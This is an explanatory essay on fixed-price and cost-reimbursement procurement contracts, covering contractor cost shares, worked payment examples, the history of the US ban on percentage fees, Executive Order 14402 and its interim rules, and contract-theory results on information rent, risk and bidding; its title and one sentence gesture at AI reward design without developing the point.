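# Fixed-price versus cost-reimbursement contracts in procurement, and what the choice suggests for AI objectives

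## How fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts pay

Procurement is the purchase of goods, services or construction by one organization, the buyer, from another, the contractor. The form of the contract hardly matters for an off-the-shelf item, because the buyer pays the list price. It matters a great deal for something not yet built, such as a bridge, a warship or custom software, because nobody knows for certain what the work will cost, and the two sides have to agree in advance who pays if it costs more than they hoped.

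Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays a price that does not change with the contractor's actual costs. Under a cost-reimbursement (or cost-plus) contract, the buyer repays any of the contractor's costs that the contract and accounting rules allow, and adds a fee. Many contracts mix the two. Engineers who train an AI system against a measurable score face a related decision about how strongly to reward a number that stands in for what they want.

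### What the buyer does not know

The buyer cannot watch the contractor closely enough to know how hard it works to hold costs down, for example whether a site manager is looking for a cheaper supplier or taking the first quote. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

The contractor also knows its own likely cost better than the buyer does, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose a job costs an efficient firm 80 and a less efficient one 100, and the buyer cannot tell which it faces. A buyer who must have the work done has to offer 100. If the firm is the efficient one, it keeps 20 that a better-informed buyer would not have paid. This extra profit is called an information rent.

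The buyer also often lacks a full description of what it wants. Complexity is how hard it is to specify the work fully before it starts, and completeness is the probability that the initial specification will need no change. Completeness is close to 1 for a repeat order of office chairs and close to 0 for the first submarine of a new class. The submarine's buyer may not even try to write a full specification, since drafting one takes time and money.

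Most of the difference between contracts comes down to one number. The contractor's share, written b, is the part of each extra dollar of cost that the contractor bears. It runs from 0 under cost-plus to 1 under a fixed price. Incentive power is the broader term for how strongly pay depends on the measured result, and in a cost contract it equals b. If the two sides agree on a target cost and a target profit, then:

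- contractor's profit = target profit − b × (final cost − target cost)
- buyer's payment = final cost + contractor's profit

When b is 1, the final cost cancels out and the buyer pays the target cost plus the target profit. When b is 0, the buyer pays the final cost plus a fixed fee.

### The main contract types

US federal agencies choose from a standard set of contract types. The *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs their purchasing, describes them in detail.

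A **firm-fixed-price** contract sets a price that does not change with the contractor's costs. The contractor keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun, so the buyer has no need to inspect its books. This form suits work that can be clearly specified and whose price the buyer can judge fair at the outset. Federal officials treat fixed prices as the default, and a presidential order of April 2026 reinforced that preference. One variant ties part of the price to an index of wages or materials, so the buyer bears the risk of market inflation while the contractor remains responsible for its own efficiency.

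In a **fixed-price incentive** contract, the two sides agree on a target cost, a target profit, a price ceiling and a formula for sharing any difference between target and final cost. The contractor's profit rises if the final cost is below target and falls if it is above. The profit has no floor, so a large enough overrun produces a loss.

A **cost-plus-incentive-fee** contract is similar, with a target cost, a target fee and a sharing formula, but it has a minimum and a maximum fee instead of a price ceiling. Once costs run far enough over target, the fee falls to its minimum and the buyer reimburses all the costs. If officials cannot write an objective formula, they may use an award fee. A designated official sets the amount on a government board's recommendation, based on the contractor's cost, schedule and technical performance.

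A **cost-plus-fixed-fee** contract repays allowed costs and adds a fee in dollars that changes only if the work itself changes. The completion form names an end product, and the contractor normally has to deliver it within the estimated cost, if possible, to collect the whole fee. If the job needs more money, the government can supply it without raising the fee. The term form buys a stated level of effort over a stated period. In either form, the contractor spends past the contract's cost ceiling at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves. Federal agencies may use cost-reimbursement contracts only when they cannot define the requirement well enough, or estimate its cost accurately enough, for a fixed price. The contractor's accounting system must also be able to track the costs of each job separately, because the buyer's payment depends on those records.

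A **time-and-materials** contract pays fixed hourly rates, which include overhead and profit, and generally repays materials at cost up to a ceiling. According to the federal text, this type of contract offers "no positive profit incentive to the contractor for cost control or labor efficiency", so the government must supervise the work.

Under a **guaranteed maximum price** contract, common in construction, the buyer repays the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, up to a stated limit. The buyer keeps any savings below the limit. The contractor pays for anything above it, unless the buyer has raised the limit by adding to the work.

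### Three contracts at three final costs

In this illustrative comparison, one contractor has a fixed price of 110, and another is paid its costs plus a fee of 7. A third has a fixed-price incentive contract with a target cost of 100, a target profit of 10 and a ceiling of 125. Under that contract, the buyer and contractor split any difference from the target cost, with 75% going to the buyer and 25% to the contractor.

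| Final cost | Fixed price of 110 | Cost plus a fee of 7 | Fixed-price incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Buyer pays 110, contractor earns 20 | Buyer pays 97, contractor earns 7 | Buyer pays 102.5, contractor earns 12.5 |
| 110 | Buyer pays 110, contractor earns 0 | Buyer pays 117, contractor earns 7 | Buyer pays 117.5, contractor earns 7.5 |
| 130 | Buyer pays 110, contractor loses 20 | Buyer pays 137, contractor earns 7 | Buyer pays 125, contractor loses 5 |

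Under the fixed price, the buyer pays the same amount however the job goes. The buyer's payment varies by 40 under cost-plus and by 22.5 under the incentive contract. Of the three, the fixed price costs the buyer the most when the job goes well and the least when it goes badly.

If the three costs are equally likely, the buyer pays 110 on average under the fixed price, 117 under cost-plus and 115 under the incentive contract. The table does not rank the contracts, though, because the contractor on the fixed price earns nothing on average, and few firms would sign on those terms. To earn an average of 7, it would have to quote 117, the same as the buyer's average payment under cost-plus. It would still face a one-in-three chance of losing 13, and most firms would want a higher price to take that risk.

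The other reason is that the table holds the final cost constant across the three columns, even though a contractor's incentive to control that cost depends on b. A firm that keeps every dollar it saves is more likely to finish at 90 than a firm that keeps none. The table does not show how much more likely, which is an empirical question.

### The point of total assumption

At a final cost of 130, the buyer would have paid 132.5 under the sharing formula alone, but the ceiling limited the payment to 125. The cost at which the ceiling starts to limit the payment is called the point of total assumption, and the terms of the contract determine it.

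The target price is the target cost plus the target profit, here 110. For each dollar of cost above target, the buyer's payment rises by its share, 0.75. The payment therefore reaches the ceiling when

110 + 0.75 × (final cost − 100) = 125

Solving for the final cost gives 100 + (125 − 110) / 0.75 = 120. In general, the point of total assumption exceeds the target cost by the gap between the ceiling price and the target price, divided by the buyer's share.

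At a cost of 120, the contractor still earns 5. It bears every dollar of cost above 120, so its profit falls to zero at 125 and it loses money beyond that. A contractor that forecasts a cost above 120 is in effect working under a firm fixed price of 125.

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract treats large overruns in the opposite way. Suppose the target cost is 100, the target fee is 7, the contractor's share is again 25%, and the fee has a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 12. The fee falls to its minimum at a cost of 120, the same cost as in the previous example. Above that, the buyer repays every extra dollar, so at a cost of 130 it pays 132. The two contracts have identical sharing terms near the target, but in a large overrun only the earlier one keeps the contractor under pressure to control costs, because the contractor then bears every extra dollar.

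### One scale for every type

The official description of the contract types is based on the same idea as b. Section *16.101 General* (2025) of the codified regulation describes a range from firm-fixed-price contracts, where the contractor has full responsibility for the costs of performance, to cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, where it has "minimal responsibility", with the incentive contracts in between. Even a cost-plus contractor has some responsibility, since it pays for costs that the rules disallow.

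| Contract type | Contractor's share b |
|---|---|
| Firm-fixed-price | 1 at every cost |
| Fixed-price incentive | The agreed share (0.25 in the example) up to the point of total assumption, then 1 |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | The agreed share between the costs that trigger the maximum and minimum fees, 0 outside them |
| Guaranteed maximum price | 0 until the limit binds, then 1 |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | 0, apart from disallowed costs and unapproved spending past the ceiling |
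| Time-and-materials | 0 on materials, 1 on the cost of each hour, below 0 on the number of hours |

Time-and-materials contracts are hard to place on the scale because labor cost can rise for two reasons, which affect the contractor differently. If wages rise, the contractor absorbs the increase, since its hourly rate is fixed. If the job takes more hours, the contractor gains. For example, if it bills 100 for an hour that costs it 90, each extra hour adds 10 to its profit, so b for hours is −10/90, or about −0.11, until billing reaches the contract's ceiling.

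The scale covers only cost. Two contracts with the same b can have very different terms for quality and delivery, and federal buyers may add separate incentives for a missile's range or an early delivery. They must pair any such incentive with a cost incentive, or at least a cost constraint. The drafters' reason is that buyers who focus a contract on a single goal may lose control of the others.

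### The fee as a percentage of cost

Under a cost-plus-percentage-of-cost contract, b is negative at every level of cost. If the fee is 10% of whatever the contractor spends, final costs of 90, 110 and 130 bring fees of 9, 11 and 13, so b is −0.1 and the contractor earns more by spending more. US federal law forbids this form, largely because of what happened when the government tried it.

The federal government began using cost-plus contracts for work it could not price in advance. Ragothaman (2023), in *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts*, dates one of the earliest to 1914, when the Navy could not estimate the cost of experiments in naval gunnery. In 1917, with the country at war, the Army's construction division used 250 of them, for about $300 million. According to the trade magazine ENR, contractors on cost-plus terms built 16 training camps, each for 20,000 to 40,000 people,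 in just over two months. The firm that built the camp at Chillicothe, Ohio, took a fixed percentage of its cost, according to a court opinion on Leagle, while six companies received orders for 22,000 Liberty aircraft engines at cost plus a fixed profit. Bethlehem Steel built ships for the government's Fleet Corporation at cost plus a fixed profit and a bonus for savings, an early form of shared savings that ended in litigation. According to the opinion in vLex's *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the bonus due under the contracts was more than $13 million, of which the Fleet Corporation paid about $8.1 million before it refused to pay more. Critics objected that cost-plus contractors had no reason to economize and that those on a percentage profited from waste. In 1918 Congress barred cost-plus contracts for housing, and the War Department dropped them for standard articles,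 whose costs manufacturers could by then forecast well enough to bid. As war approached again, Congress authorized cost-plus contracts with a fixed fee for outlying naval bases in April 1939, which allowed work to begin before the plans were complete, according to a history in the Navy Department Library.

The general ban on percentage fees probably dates from an act of July 2, 1940. Ragothaman dates it to a bill of May 1919, but in *Muschany v. United States* (1945) the U.S. Supreme Court worked from the 1940 ban and found no earlier restriction on how the War Department bought land. The Senate's version of the 1940 act would have outlawed every cost-plus contract, but the final text outlawed only the percentage fee and expressly allowed a fixed fee.

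In *Muschany*, the War Department had hired an agent to collect purchase options on land for a munitions plant in Missouri, at a commission of 5% of each sale price. It later repudiated many of the deals, arguing among other things that they broke the 1940 ban. It had accepted a price of $4,500 for one parcel, for which the average valuation was $1,972 among eight government witnesses and $4,546 among seven witnesses for the other side. Justice Hugo Black pointed out in dissent that the agent earned less when the land cost less. The majority conceded that the arrangement may have been improvident but upheld the contracts because the government knew the full price, including the commission, when it accepted each option.

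According to the majority, the danger Congress had in mind arises only after signing, when the buyer is bound to pay costs that are not yet determined. From then on, a contractor whose fee is a percentage of costs has a reason to "pay liberally for reimbursable items", in Justice Stanley Reed's words. A bidder may still set its price by adding 10% to its expected costs, because the total is fixed before anyone commits. New Zealand's war contracts had the same problem in the 1940s. NZETC's *Incentives to Inefficiency*, a chapter from a history of that country's war economy, describes contractors who no longer had a reason to save labor time or watch their subcontractors' prices, since they took a markup on every increase.

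The ban on cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts still stands. It also covers subcontracts, except under a firm-fixed-price main contract, where a subcontractor's spending cannot change what the government pays. *Cost contracts*, the federal statute as published by Counsel Stack, generally limits a fixed fee to 10% of the estimated cost. Because the cap depends on estimated rather than actual cost and the fee is a fixed dollar amount, a contractor cannot raise its fee by overspending, as it could under the banned contracts, but it doesn't earn a larger fee by spending less either.

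## The case for fixed prices

The main argument for fixed prices is that, unlike fixed fees, they give the contractor a reason to look for savings. The strength of this argument depends on how much the contractor's extra effort lowers costs and on who keeps the savings.

### The effort rule

Suppose a job costs 110 if the contractor makes no special effort to save money, and each unit of effort, written e, lowers the cost by 1:

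cost of the job = 110 − e

Effort is costly to the contractor too. Managers spend their time looking for cheaper suppliers, and good engineers leave other projects to work on this one. Most of this cost doesn't appear in the accounts, so the buyer can't reimburse it. Suppose that e units of effort cost the contractor the equivalent of e²/40. The cost rises with the square of effort because each saving is harder to find than the last. The first unit of effort costs the contractor about 0.03, the tenth about 0.48 and the twentieth about 0.98.

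The contractor bears a share b of the job's cost, so each unit of effort adds b to its profit. Leaving out everything that effort does not change, the contractor picks the e that gives the largest value of

b × e − e²/40

An extra unit of effort earns b and costs e/20 at the margin. The contractor stops when the two are equal, so

e = 20b

This is the effort rule. To find what the work really costs, add the contractor's effort to the cost in its accounts.

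| Contractor's share b | Effort e | Cost in the accounts | Cost of the effort | Total cost | Part of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost-plus) | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 105 | 0.6 | 105.6 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 15 | 95 | 5.6 | 100.6 | 94% |
| 1 (fixed price) | 20 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100% |

A fixed price gives the lowest total cost, but letting the contractor keep half of any savings achieves three quarters of the gain, because the contractor makes the easiest savings first. The first ten units of effort save 10 and cost 2.5, a net gain of 7.5. The next ten also save 10 but cost 7.5, so they add only 2.5.

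The three-quarters figure does not depend on the number 20. If the rule were e = 2b, with the cost of effort rising ten times as fast, a half share would still bring three quarters of the gain, but the full gain would be 1 instead of 10. When the contractor has little control over the cost, a fixed price saves little. How much control contractors have is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

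The figure depends on savings coming in small steps. Suppose instead that the only saving available is a big one. Reorganizing the site would cut the bill by 10 but take the contractor unrecorded effort worth 6. A contractor with a share of 0.5 would gain 5, less than the effort is worth, so it would leave the site as it is. It would reorganize only if its share were above 0.6. In a case like this, a share of 0.5 produces none of the gain, and the argument for a fully fixed price is much stronger than the table suggests.

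### Who gets the saving

In the example, a contractor on a fixed price records spending of 90 but needs a price of at least 100, because it also puts in effort worth 10. If several equally efficient firms bid, any of them can profitably undercut a price above 100, so competition pushes the price down toward 100. Under cost-plus, the buyer would have repaid 110. The buyer therefore gets the whole net saving of 10, even though it never sees the effort that produced it.

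Competition for a cost-plus contract cannot do this. Firms can compete on the fee and submit low cost estimates, but the buyer repays what the winner actually spends.

If only one contractor can do the work, however, that firm may know that the buyer would otherwise pay 110 under cost-plus. It can then hold out for a price just below 110 and keep nearly all the saving, so the buyer hardly benefits even though the work costs less to do. Most real cases fall between these two outcomes, partly because contractors differ in efficiency and earn information rents on what the buyer does not know. The later evidence on final prices bears on how much of the saving reaches the buyer in practice.

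A buyer can also undo the incentive by accident. An auditor who examined the fixed-price contractor's books would see a profit of 10 on costs of 90 and might well decide that the buyer had overpaid, although the profit only compensates the firm for its effort. If the buyer then sets the price of the next order at 90, the contractor learns that cutting costs now will lower its price later, and it will try less hard.

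### Budgets, audits and early decisions

Three more arguments for fixed prices have nothing to do with effort.

A fixed price lets the buyer plan its budget. In the three-contract comparison above, the cost-plus payment ranged from 97 to 137 depending on how the job went. A cautious agency would have to reserve 137 and would learn only at the end how much of that, up to 40, it could have spent on something else. An agency that signs at a fixed price can commit the rest of its budget the same day. This holds only if the contractor can absorb a loss. A firm that would lose more by finishing the job than by abandoning it may default, and the buyer then has to find a replacement at the current market price.

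Fixed-price contracts also need less auditing. US federal agencies may award a cost-reimbursement contract only if they have enough staff to manage it, and they must name a representative to monitor the contractor's performance and cost controls. These conditions appear in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), the interim contracting rules that four senior procurement officials sent to agencies in June 2026. Officials who want a cost-reimbursement contract must also explain in writing how they will manage risks such as a poor accounting system or weak internal controls. For most firm-fixed-price contracts, they don't have to document the choice of contract type. The buyer still has to check that the contractor delivered what it promised.

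Audit costs weaken the result that a half share brings most of the gain. A contract that splits overruns needs the same audits as cost-plus, because the sharing formula uses the final cost. If auditing costs 2 in the example, the totals become 112 under cost-plus, 104.5 with a half share and 100 under a fixed price. The half share then saves 7.5 out of a possible 12, or about 63% of the gain instead of 75%.

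The last argument is that a fixed price makes the buyer decide early what it wants, since bidders can't price a job until they know what it is. Suppose two offices in a department want a new case-management system but disagree about whether it must work offline. They have to settle this before asking for fixed-price bids. Under cost-plus, they could leave it until the contractor had built half the system, when changing course would be more expensive. *Executive Order Encourages Fixed Price Federal Contracting* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) associates the current US push for fixed prices with more defined deliverables when the government asks for offers, but also with less flexibility and more cost risk for contractors.

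### Executive Order 14402

Executive Order 14402, which President Donald Trump signed on April 30, 2026, contains most of the arguments for fixed prices. It appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026). The administration complains that federal procurement has tolerated "unpredictable costs, bloated overhead, and weak performance incentives". It argues that under cost reimbursement, the government guarantees contractors their allowable costs, often accepts poorly defined deliverables, and gives contractors little incentive to control spending. It cites private companies as a model because they often fix a price for a well-defined outcome and tie profit to performance. It accepts that cost reimbursement can be appropriate for research and for developing major systems before production, but it wants such contracts to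 be exceptions that senior officials answer for.

The effort rule supports the claim about incentives. The comparison with private companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because those companies are buying well-defined outcomes, and their practice is little guide to how a government agency should buy something it can't yet define. The order also contains no estimate of how much the change would save.

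The only spending figure in the order is about $120 billion, the amount agencies obligated in fiscal year 2024 on "cost-reimbursement consulting contracts alone". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, also limits the figure to consulting contracts. Some summaries have dropped this qualifier. Ballotpedia's *New EO on federal contracting* (2026), for example, attributes to the order a figure of about $120 billion for cost-reimbursement contracts in general, next to an overall federal figure of about $755 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 16%, which understates the share of cost-reimbursement contracts because the $120 billion covers only consulting. The word "alone" implies that the full amount is larger, but neither the order nor the fact sheet gives it.

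The order tells agencies to use fixed-price contracts as far as the law allows. A contracting officer who wants any other type must justify it in writing to the head of the agency. Above a certain value, the agency head must also approve the contract in writing:

- $100 million at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense
- $35 million at NASA
- $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security
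- $10 million everywhere else

An agency head may delegate the approval only to non-career employees, meaning political appointees. If a contract is partly fixed-price, only the value of the rest counts toward the threshold.

Within 90 days, each agency head also had to review the agency's ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and try to modify, restructure or renegotiate them toward fixed prices and performance-based incentives. Every six months, agency heads must report to the White House Office of Management and Budget the number and value of the non-fixed-price contracts they have approved, with the justifications.

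The order exempts some contracts from the agency head's approval and the ten-contract review. These are contracts that support the response to an emergency, a major disaster or a military contingency operation, and contracts for research and development or pre-production development for major systems. The contracting officer must still provide a written justification for them, as the order requires for every contract that isn't fixed-price.

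### Which contracts count as fixed-price

The order is less strict than a rule that b must equal 1. It uses the federal regulation's definition of fixed-price contracts, but it also accepts contracts that tie profit to performance-based metrics "when appropriate". According to Mondaq's *Fixed Price First Choice*, it is unclear exactly which contracts the order prefers, and they may include incentive contracts.

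The phrase about performance mixes two incentives. A fixed price rewards the contractor for cutting its own costs. It does not reward work that exceeds expectations, which the administration also says it wants, because the price is the same for adequate and excellent work. A buyer who wants better than adequate work has to add one of the separate incentives described earlier.

The interim rules that Rhodes and colleagues sent out narrow the definition. A fixed-price incentive contract needs no special justification if its incentives depend only on factors other than cost. That exemption does not cover contracts in which the buyer and contractor share overruns, so an agency head would apparently have to approve a large one, just as for cost-plus. In the worked example, a half-share contract of that kind brings three quarters of the gain, and a cost-plus contract brings none of it. Treating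 them alike makes sense if auditing is expensive or savings come in large lumps. Otherwise, the rules discourage a contract that achieves most of the policy's purpose.

On other points, the interim rules are looser than the order. They require the special justification only above the dollar thresholds, and they exempt emergencies, research and development, and pre-production development. For smaller contracts, officials must still explain in their ordinary planning documents why they chose any type other than firm-fixed-price. The new requirement applies to solicitations issued from July 15, 2026. It also applies to existing contracts with at least 18 months left, for which agencies have until July 15, 2027 to comply.

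### The proposed rewrite of Part 16

The interim rules work through deviations, which let an agency depart from the published regulation. To make the policy permanent, the government has to amend the regulation. On September 18, 2026, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the federal purchasing rules, proposed a new version of Part 16, the part on contract types. The council took comments until October 19.

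Under the proposal, officials would have to justify any non-fixed-price contract in writing and, above set thresholds, get the agency head's approval, as the order requires. The proposal is more permissive in other ways, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). Officials could use a contract type that the regulation does not list if that type serves the government's interests and no statute forbids it. The percentage fee would remain banned by statute. Bidders could also propose a different contract type from the one the agency had in mind if the agency includes an optional clause allowing it.

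ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) reports a change that would let agencies buy metered services, such as cloud computing, as firm-fixed-price purchases. The price of each unit would be fixed, so the provider would have an incentive to cut its cost per unit. But the total bill would still vary with the agency's use, so the agency would not get the predictable budget that a fixed price is supposed to provide.

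The Part 16 rewrite is part of a larger project to replace the whole regulation. The council had issued eight of 12 planned proposals by late September. The proposals do not include a date for the final rules, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

A second order on contracting, "Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting", followed on November 20, 2026, but none of its sections concerns contract type. It requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to follow instructions to withhold communications that the executive branch considers privileged. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14438, and Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive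 Branch* (2026) describes it section by section.

### Renegotiating contracts already under way

The reviews of each agency's ten largest contracts were due by about July 29, 2026, according to Schwabe's *Fixed Price First* (2026). The order directs agency heads to send their reports on non-fixed-price contracts to the budget office but does not require anyone to publish them.

Converting a contract halfway through is harder than choosing the right type at the start, because the government can't simply rewrite the remaining years. Many federal contracts include options that let the agency extend the work on terms agreed in advance, and the agency must exercise them exactly as written. Wiley's lawyers, in *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), expect some contractors to renegotiate prices for fear that the agency will otherwise let the option lapse.

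A contractor several years into a job has a good idea of what the rest will cost, and it will accept a fixed price only if the price covers that. The agency is in a better position than a first-time buyer, though, because it has seen the contractor's cost records under cost reimbursement. The best candidates for conversion to a fixed price are probably jobs that have become routine, where both sides know the cost. Federal rules already advised against staying on cost-reimbursement terms once experience gives officials a basis for firmer pricing, and the interim text keeps that advice.

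President Barack Obama had already warned agency heads in a March 2009 memorandum about the risks of relying too heavily on cost-reimbursement and noncompetitive contracts (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Fifteen years later, agencies were still committing $120 billion a year to consulting on cost-reimbursement terms. Perhaps officials ignored the advice, or had requirements they couldn't describe well enough to price. These explanations have opposite implications for a stricter default, and the spending figure is consistent with both.

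### Fixed prices on vague requirements

The second explanation points to an objection that the effort rule does not answer. In the example, everyone knows what the job is, and only the contractor's effort affects the cost. If the requirement is vague, fixing the price does not remove the uncertainty.

Suppose an agency wants software that will "connect to existing records systems". The job costs 90 if that means one system and 130 if it means five. A bidder that thinks the two readings equally likely might quote 110 plus something for the risk. An agency that wanted only one system then pays at least 20 more than the work costs. Another bidder might assume the narrow reading, quote 90 and win. When the agency asks for the other four systems, that bidder sets the price with no rivals left to undercut it. If the agency can't afford the change, it gets software that connects to one system.

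Competition makes the problem of vague requirements worse. The lowest bid usually comes from a firm that can do the job cheaply if the requirement is clear, but if it is vague, the lowest bid may come from the firm that has read it most narrowly.

Federal officials have accepted part of this objection. Under a firm-fixed-price level-of-effort contract, an agency pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of work over a stated period on a task it can describe "only in general terms". The agency still bears the risk that the work will not produce what it needs. The interim rules from Rhodes and colleagues require the same approval for a large contract of this type as for a large cost-plus one, so an agency can't satisfy the fixed-price default just by attaching a fixed sum to an unclear task.

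A defender of fixed prices can also argue that an agency with a vague requirement should finish writing it. That is often right, especially for services the agency has bought many times before. Under the interim rules, if an agency can define only part of the job, officials should consider fixing the price of that part. For instance, a buyer could pay for design work on a cost basis and then ask for a fixed price to build the result.

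Neither answer is enough when the buyer can learn what it needs only by doing the work. The exemptions cover emergencies, research and pre-production development, but not, for example, a large software system that no agency would classify as research. Lawyers at Wiley argue that the challenge has always been deciding whether a fixed price, which has to include contingencies and risks, is the most cost-effective way to buy a particular product or service. They also expect the new approvals to delay contracts of other types. Such delays would give an official with a deadline and a half-written requirement a reason to choose a fixed price even when it doesn't suit the work. Morgan Lewis advises contractors to watch for solicitations in which the contract type does not fit the requirements and the risk.

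## The case for sharing costs between buyer and contractor

A buyer that knows exactly what it wants may still not know what the work should cost. Sharing costs lets it recover part of the information rent that an efficient contractor earns under a fixed price, but the contractor then puts less effort into keeping costs down.

### What one fixed price overpays

In the effort example, everyone knew the job's base cost, before any savings, was 110. Suppose instead that the base cost is either 100 or 110, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. As before, a contractor with share b lowers the cost by 20b, through effort worth 10b². The buyer needs the work done and has only one contractor available.

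A contractor on a fixed price saves 20 through effort that costs it the equivalent of 10, so it will accept a price 10 below its base cost. That price is 90 for the low-cost contractor and 100 for the high-cost one. A buyer who knew which contractor it faced would pay 95 on average. A buyer who doesn't know, and can offer only one price, has to offer 100 to be sure that either contractor will accept. The low-cost contractor then receives 10 more than it needs, which is called an information rent.

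Paying actual costs removes the rent but also the effort. The buyer pays 100 or 110, an average of 105.

### A choice of two contracts

The buyer can do better by letting the contractor choose between a fixed price and a contract that shares costs. It designs the shared-cost contract so that the high-cost contractor just breaks even. If that contractor's share is b, it records a cost of 110 − 20b and its effort costs it the equivalent of 10b², so the buyer must pay it 110 − 20b + 10b². When b is 0.5, the payment is 102.5. The two sides could write this as a target cost of 100 and a target profit of 2.5, with any difference from the target cost split evenly.

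If the low-cost contractor chose the same contract, it would make the same effort and record a cost 10 lower. It would keep a share b of that difference, giving it a rent of 10b. At b = 0.5, it would record a cost of 90 and earn a profit of 7.5, of which 2.5 compensates it for its effort and 5 is rent.

To draw the low-cost contractor away from the shared-cost contract, the fixed price has to leave it the same rent:

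fixed price = 90 + 10b

At b = 0.5, this fixed price is 95. The low-cost contractor spends 80, puts in effort worth 10 and keeps 5, exactly what it would have earned by sharing costs, so a slightly higher price would make it prefer the fixed-price contract. The buyer benefits because it would have paid this contractor 97.5 under the shared-cost contract. The high-cost contractor needs 100 under any fixed price, so it turns down 95 and shares costs instead. Each contractor's choice of contract therefore reveals its cost.

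The buyer's expected bill is the average of the two payments:

½ × (90 + 10b) + ½ × (110 − 20b + 10b²) = 100 − 5b + 5b²

This equals 100 when b is 0 and again when b is 1. It is lowest at b = 0.5, where it is 98.75.

| Contract | Bill if the base cost is 100 | Bill if the base cost is 110 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| One fixed price of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Choice of a fixed price of 95 or a half share | 95 | 102.5 | 98.75 |
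| Full information | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A larger b makes the high-cost contractor work harder, but it also raises the rent that the low-cost contractor can demand. The best b therefore depends on how likely each type of contractor is. If the chance of a low base cost is only one third, the buyer pays the rent less often, and the best b rises to 0.75. If the chance is two thirds, the best b is 0, and the buyer offers a choice between a fixed price of 90 and plain cost-plus. At even odds, narrowing the gap between the base costs from 10 to 2 raises the best b to 0.9, because the low-cost contractor can then demand little rent.

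### Laffont and Tirole's general result

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out the general version of this problem in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986) and developed the theory further in a 1993 book. Their contractor can have any base cost within a range, and the buyer offers a menu of linear contracts, each with its own cost share and fixed payment. As Barbosa (2009) summarizes in *Free-Riding in Procurement Design*, the most efficient contractor chooses a fixed price, the least efficient chooses a contract at or close to cost-plus, and the others choose contracts in between.

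The menu has the same effect as a single payment rule that curves upward, so that the buyer's share of an extra dollar rises with the final cost. Evans (2010) describes how to convert the curve into a menu. The buyer can draw a tangent at every point on the curve, and each tangent is a linear contract. A contractor that knows its own likely cost picks the line that pays best at that cost, which is the tangent at that point. Linear contracts also keep the average payment the same when chance raises and lowers costs equally, for example if bad weather adds 5 to the cost as often as good weather removes 5.

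The theory treats rent as a cost to the buyer, which is right for a private company. For a government, rent is a transfer from taxpayers to a firm's owners, and whether it counts as a loss depends on what the government values. The lecture notes *Rate-of-Return Regulation and Government Procurement* describe a case where the government gives the firm's profit the same weight as the taxpayers' money, but every dollar of tax does some extra damage to the economy. If that damage is 25 cents per dollar, the best cost share for the high-cost contractor in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A government that doesn't mind who ends up with the money should therefore stay close to a fixed price. The argument for sharing costs is strongest for a buyer who wants the lowest possible bill.

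### Risk

The rent arises because the contractor knows its cost before it signs. If it learns the cost only after signing, a fixed price of 95 gives it a profit of 5 or a loss of 5 with equal probability. A contractor that cares only about its average profit would accept, and the buyer would pay no more on average than if it had full information.

Few contractors care only about their average profit. A small firm with one large job can't offset a loss on it with gains elsewhere, so it wants a higher price for bearing the risk. This gives the buyer a reason to share costs, apart from any concern about rent.

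Suppose everyone knows that the base cost is 110 but luck can move it in either direction, and the contractor would want an extra 10 to bear all of that risk. In the standard model, the premium grows with the square of the share, so a contractor bearing half of the risk wants only 2.5. The buyer then pays

110 − 20b + 10b² + 10b²

The buyer's expected cost is 110 under either cost-plus or a fixed price, but 105 if the contractor bears half the cost risk (b = 0.5). If the contractor charged a premium of 5 for bearing the full risk, the best share for it to bear would be two thirds.

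Cost-plus is never the best choice in this calculation, however risk-averse the contractor is. Having the contractor bear even a small share of the costs encourages it to make the easiest savings, while exposing it to hardly any risk.

### Bidding

McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, combined the effort problem with risk and competition. In their model, several firms submit sealed bids for a government contract, each knowing its own expected cost, and the buyer looks for the best linear contract to offer all of them. They found that the best contract usually shares costs between buyer and contractor, is sometimes fixed-price, and is never cost-plus.

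Cost-plus also does badly because it keeps competition from revealing which firm has the lower cost. Suppose two firms bid, each equally likely to have a base cost of 100 or 110. Under cost-plus, neither firm loses anything from a high cost, so both ask for the same fee, the buyer has to pick at random, and the bill averages 105. If the winner bears even a tiny share of the cost, a low-cost firm can bid slightly less than a high-cost one. The buyer then gets a low-cost firm unless both bidders are high-cost, and the average bill drops to about 102.5, even if neither firm makes any real effort to cut costs.

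A contractor that bears a larger share of the cost puts in more effort, but a low-cost firm also earns more rent when its rival is high-cost. With two bidders, the best share is 0.75, and the buyer's average bill is 96.9, compared with 97.5 for a fixed-price auction. With five bidders, at least two are likely to be low-cost, so there is little rent for the buyer to recover. The best share is then 0.92, which saves the buyer less than 0.1 compared with a fixed price.

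Laffont and Tirole's *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* reaches a similar conclusion for auctions with a different kind of menu. Bidders announce their expected costs, and the winner still works under a linear incentive contract, whose fixed payment falls as its announced cost rises. Competition therefore weakens the case for sharing costs but doesn't always remove it.

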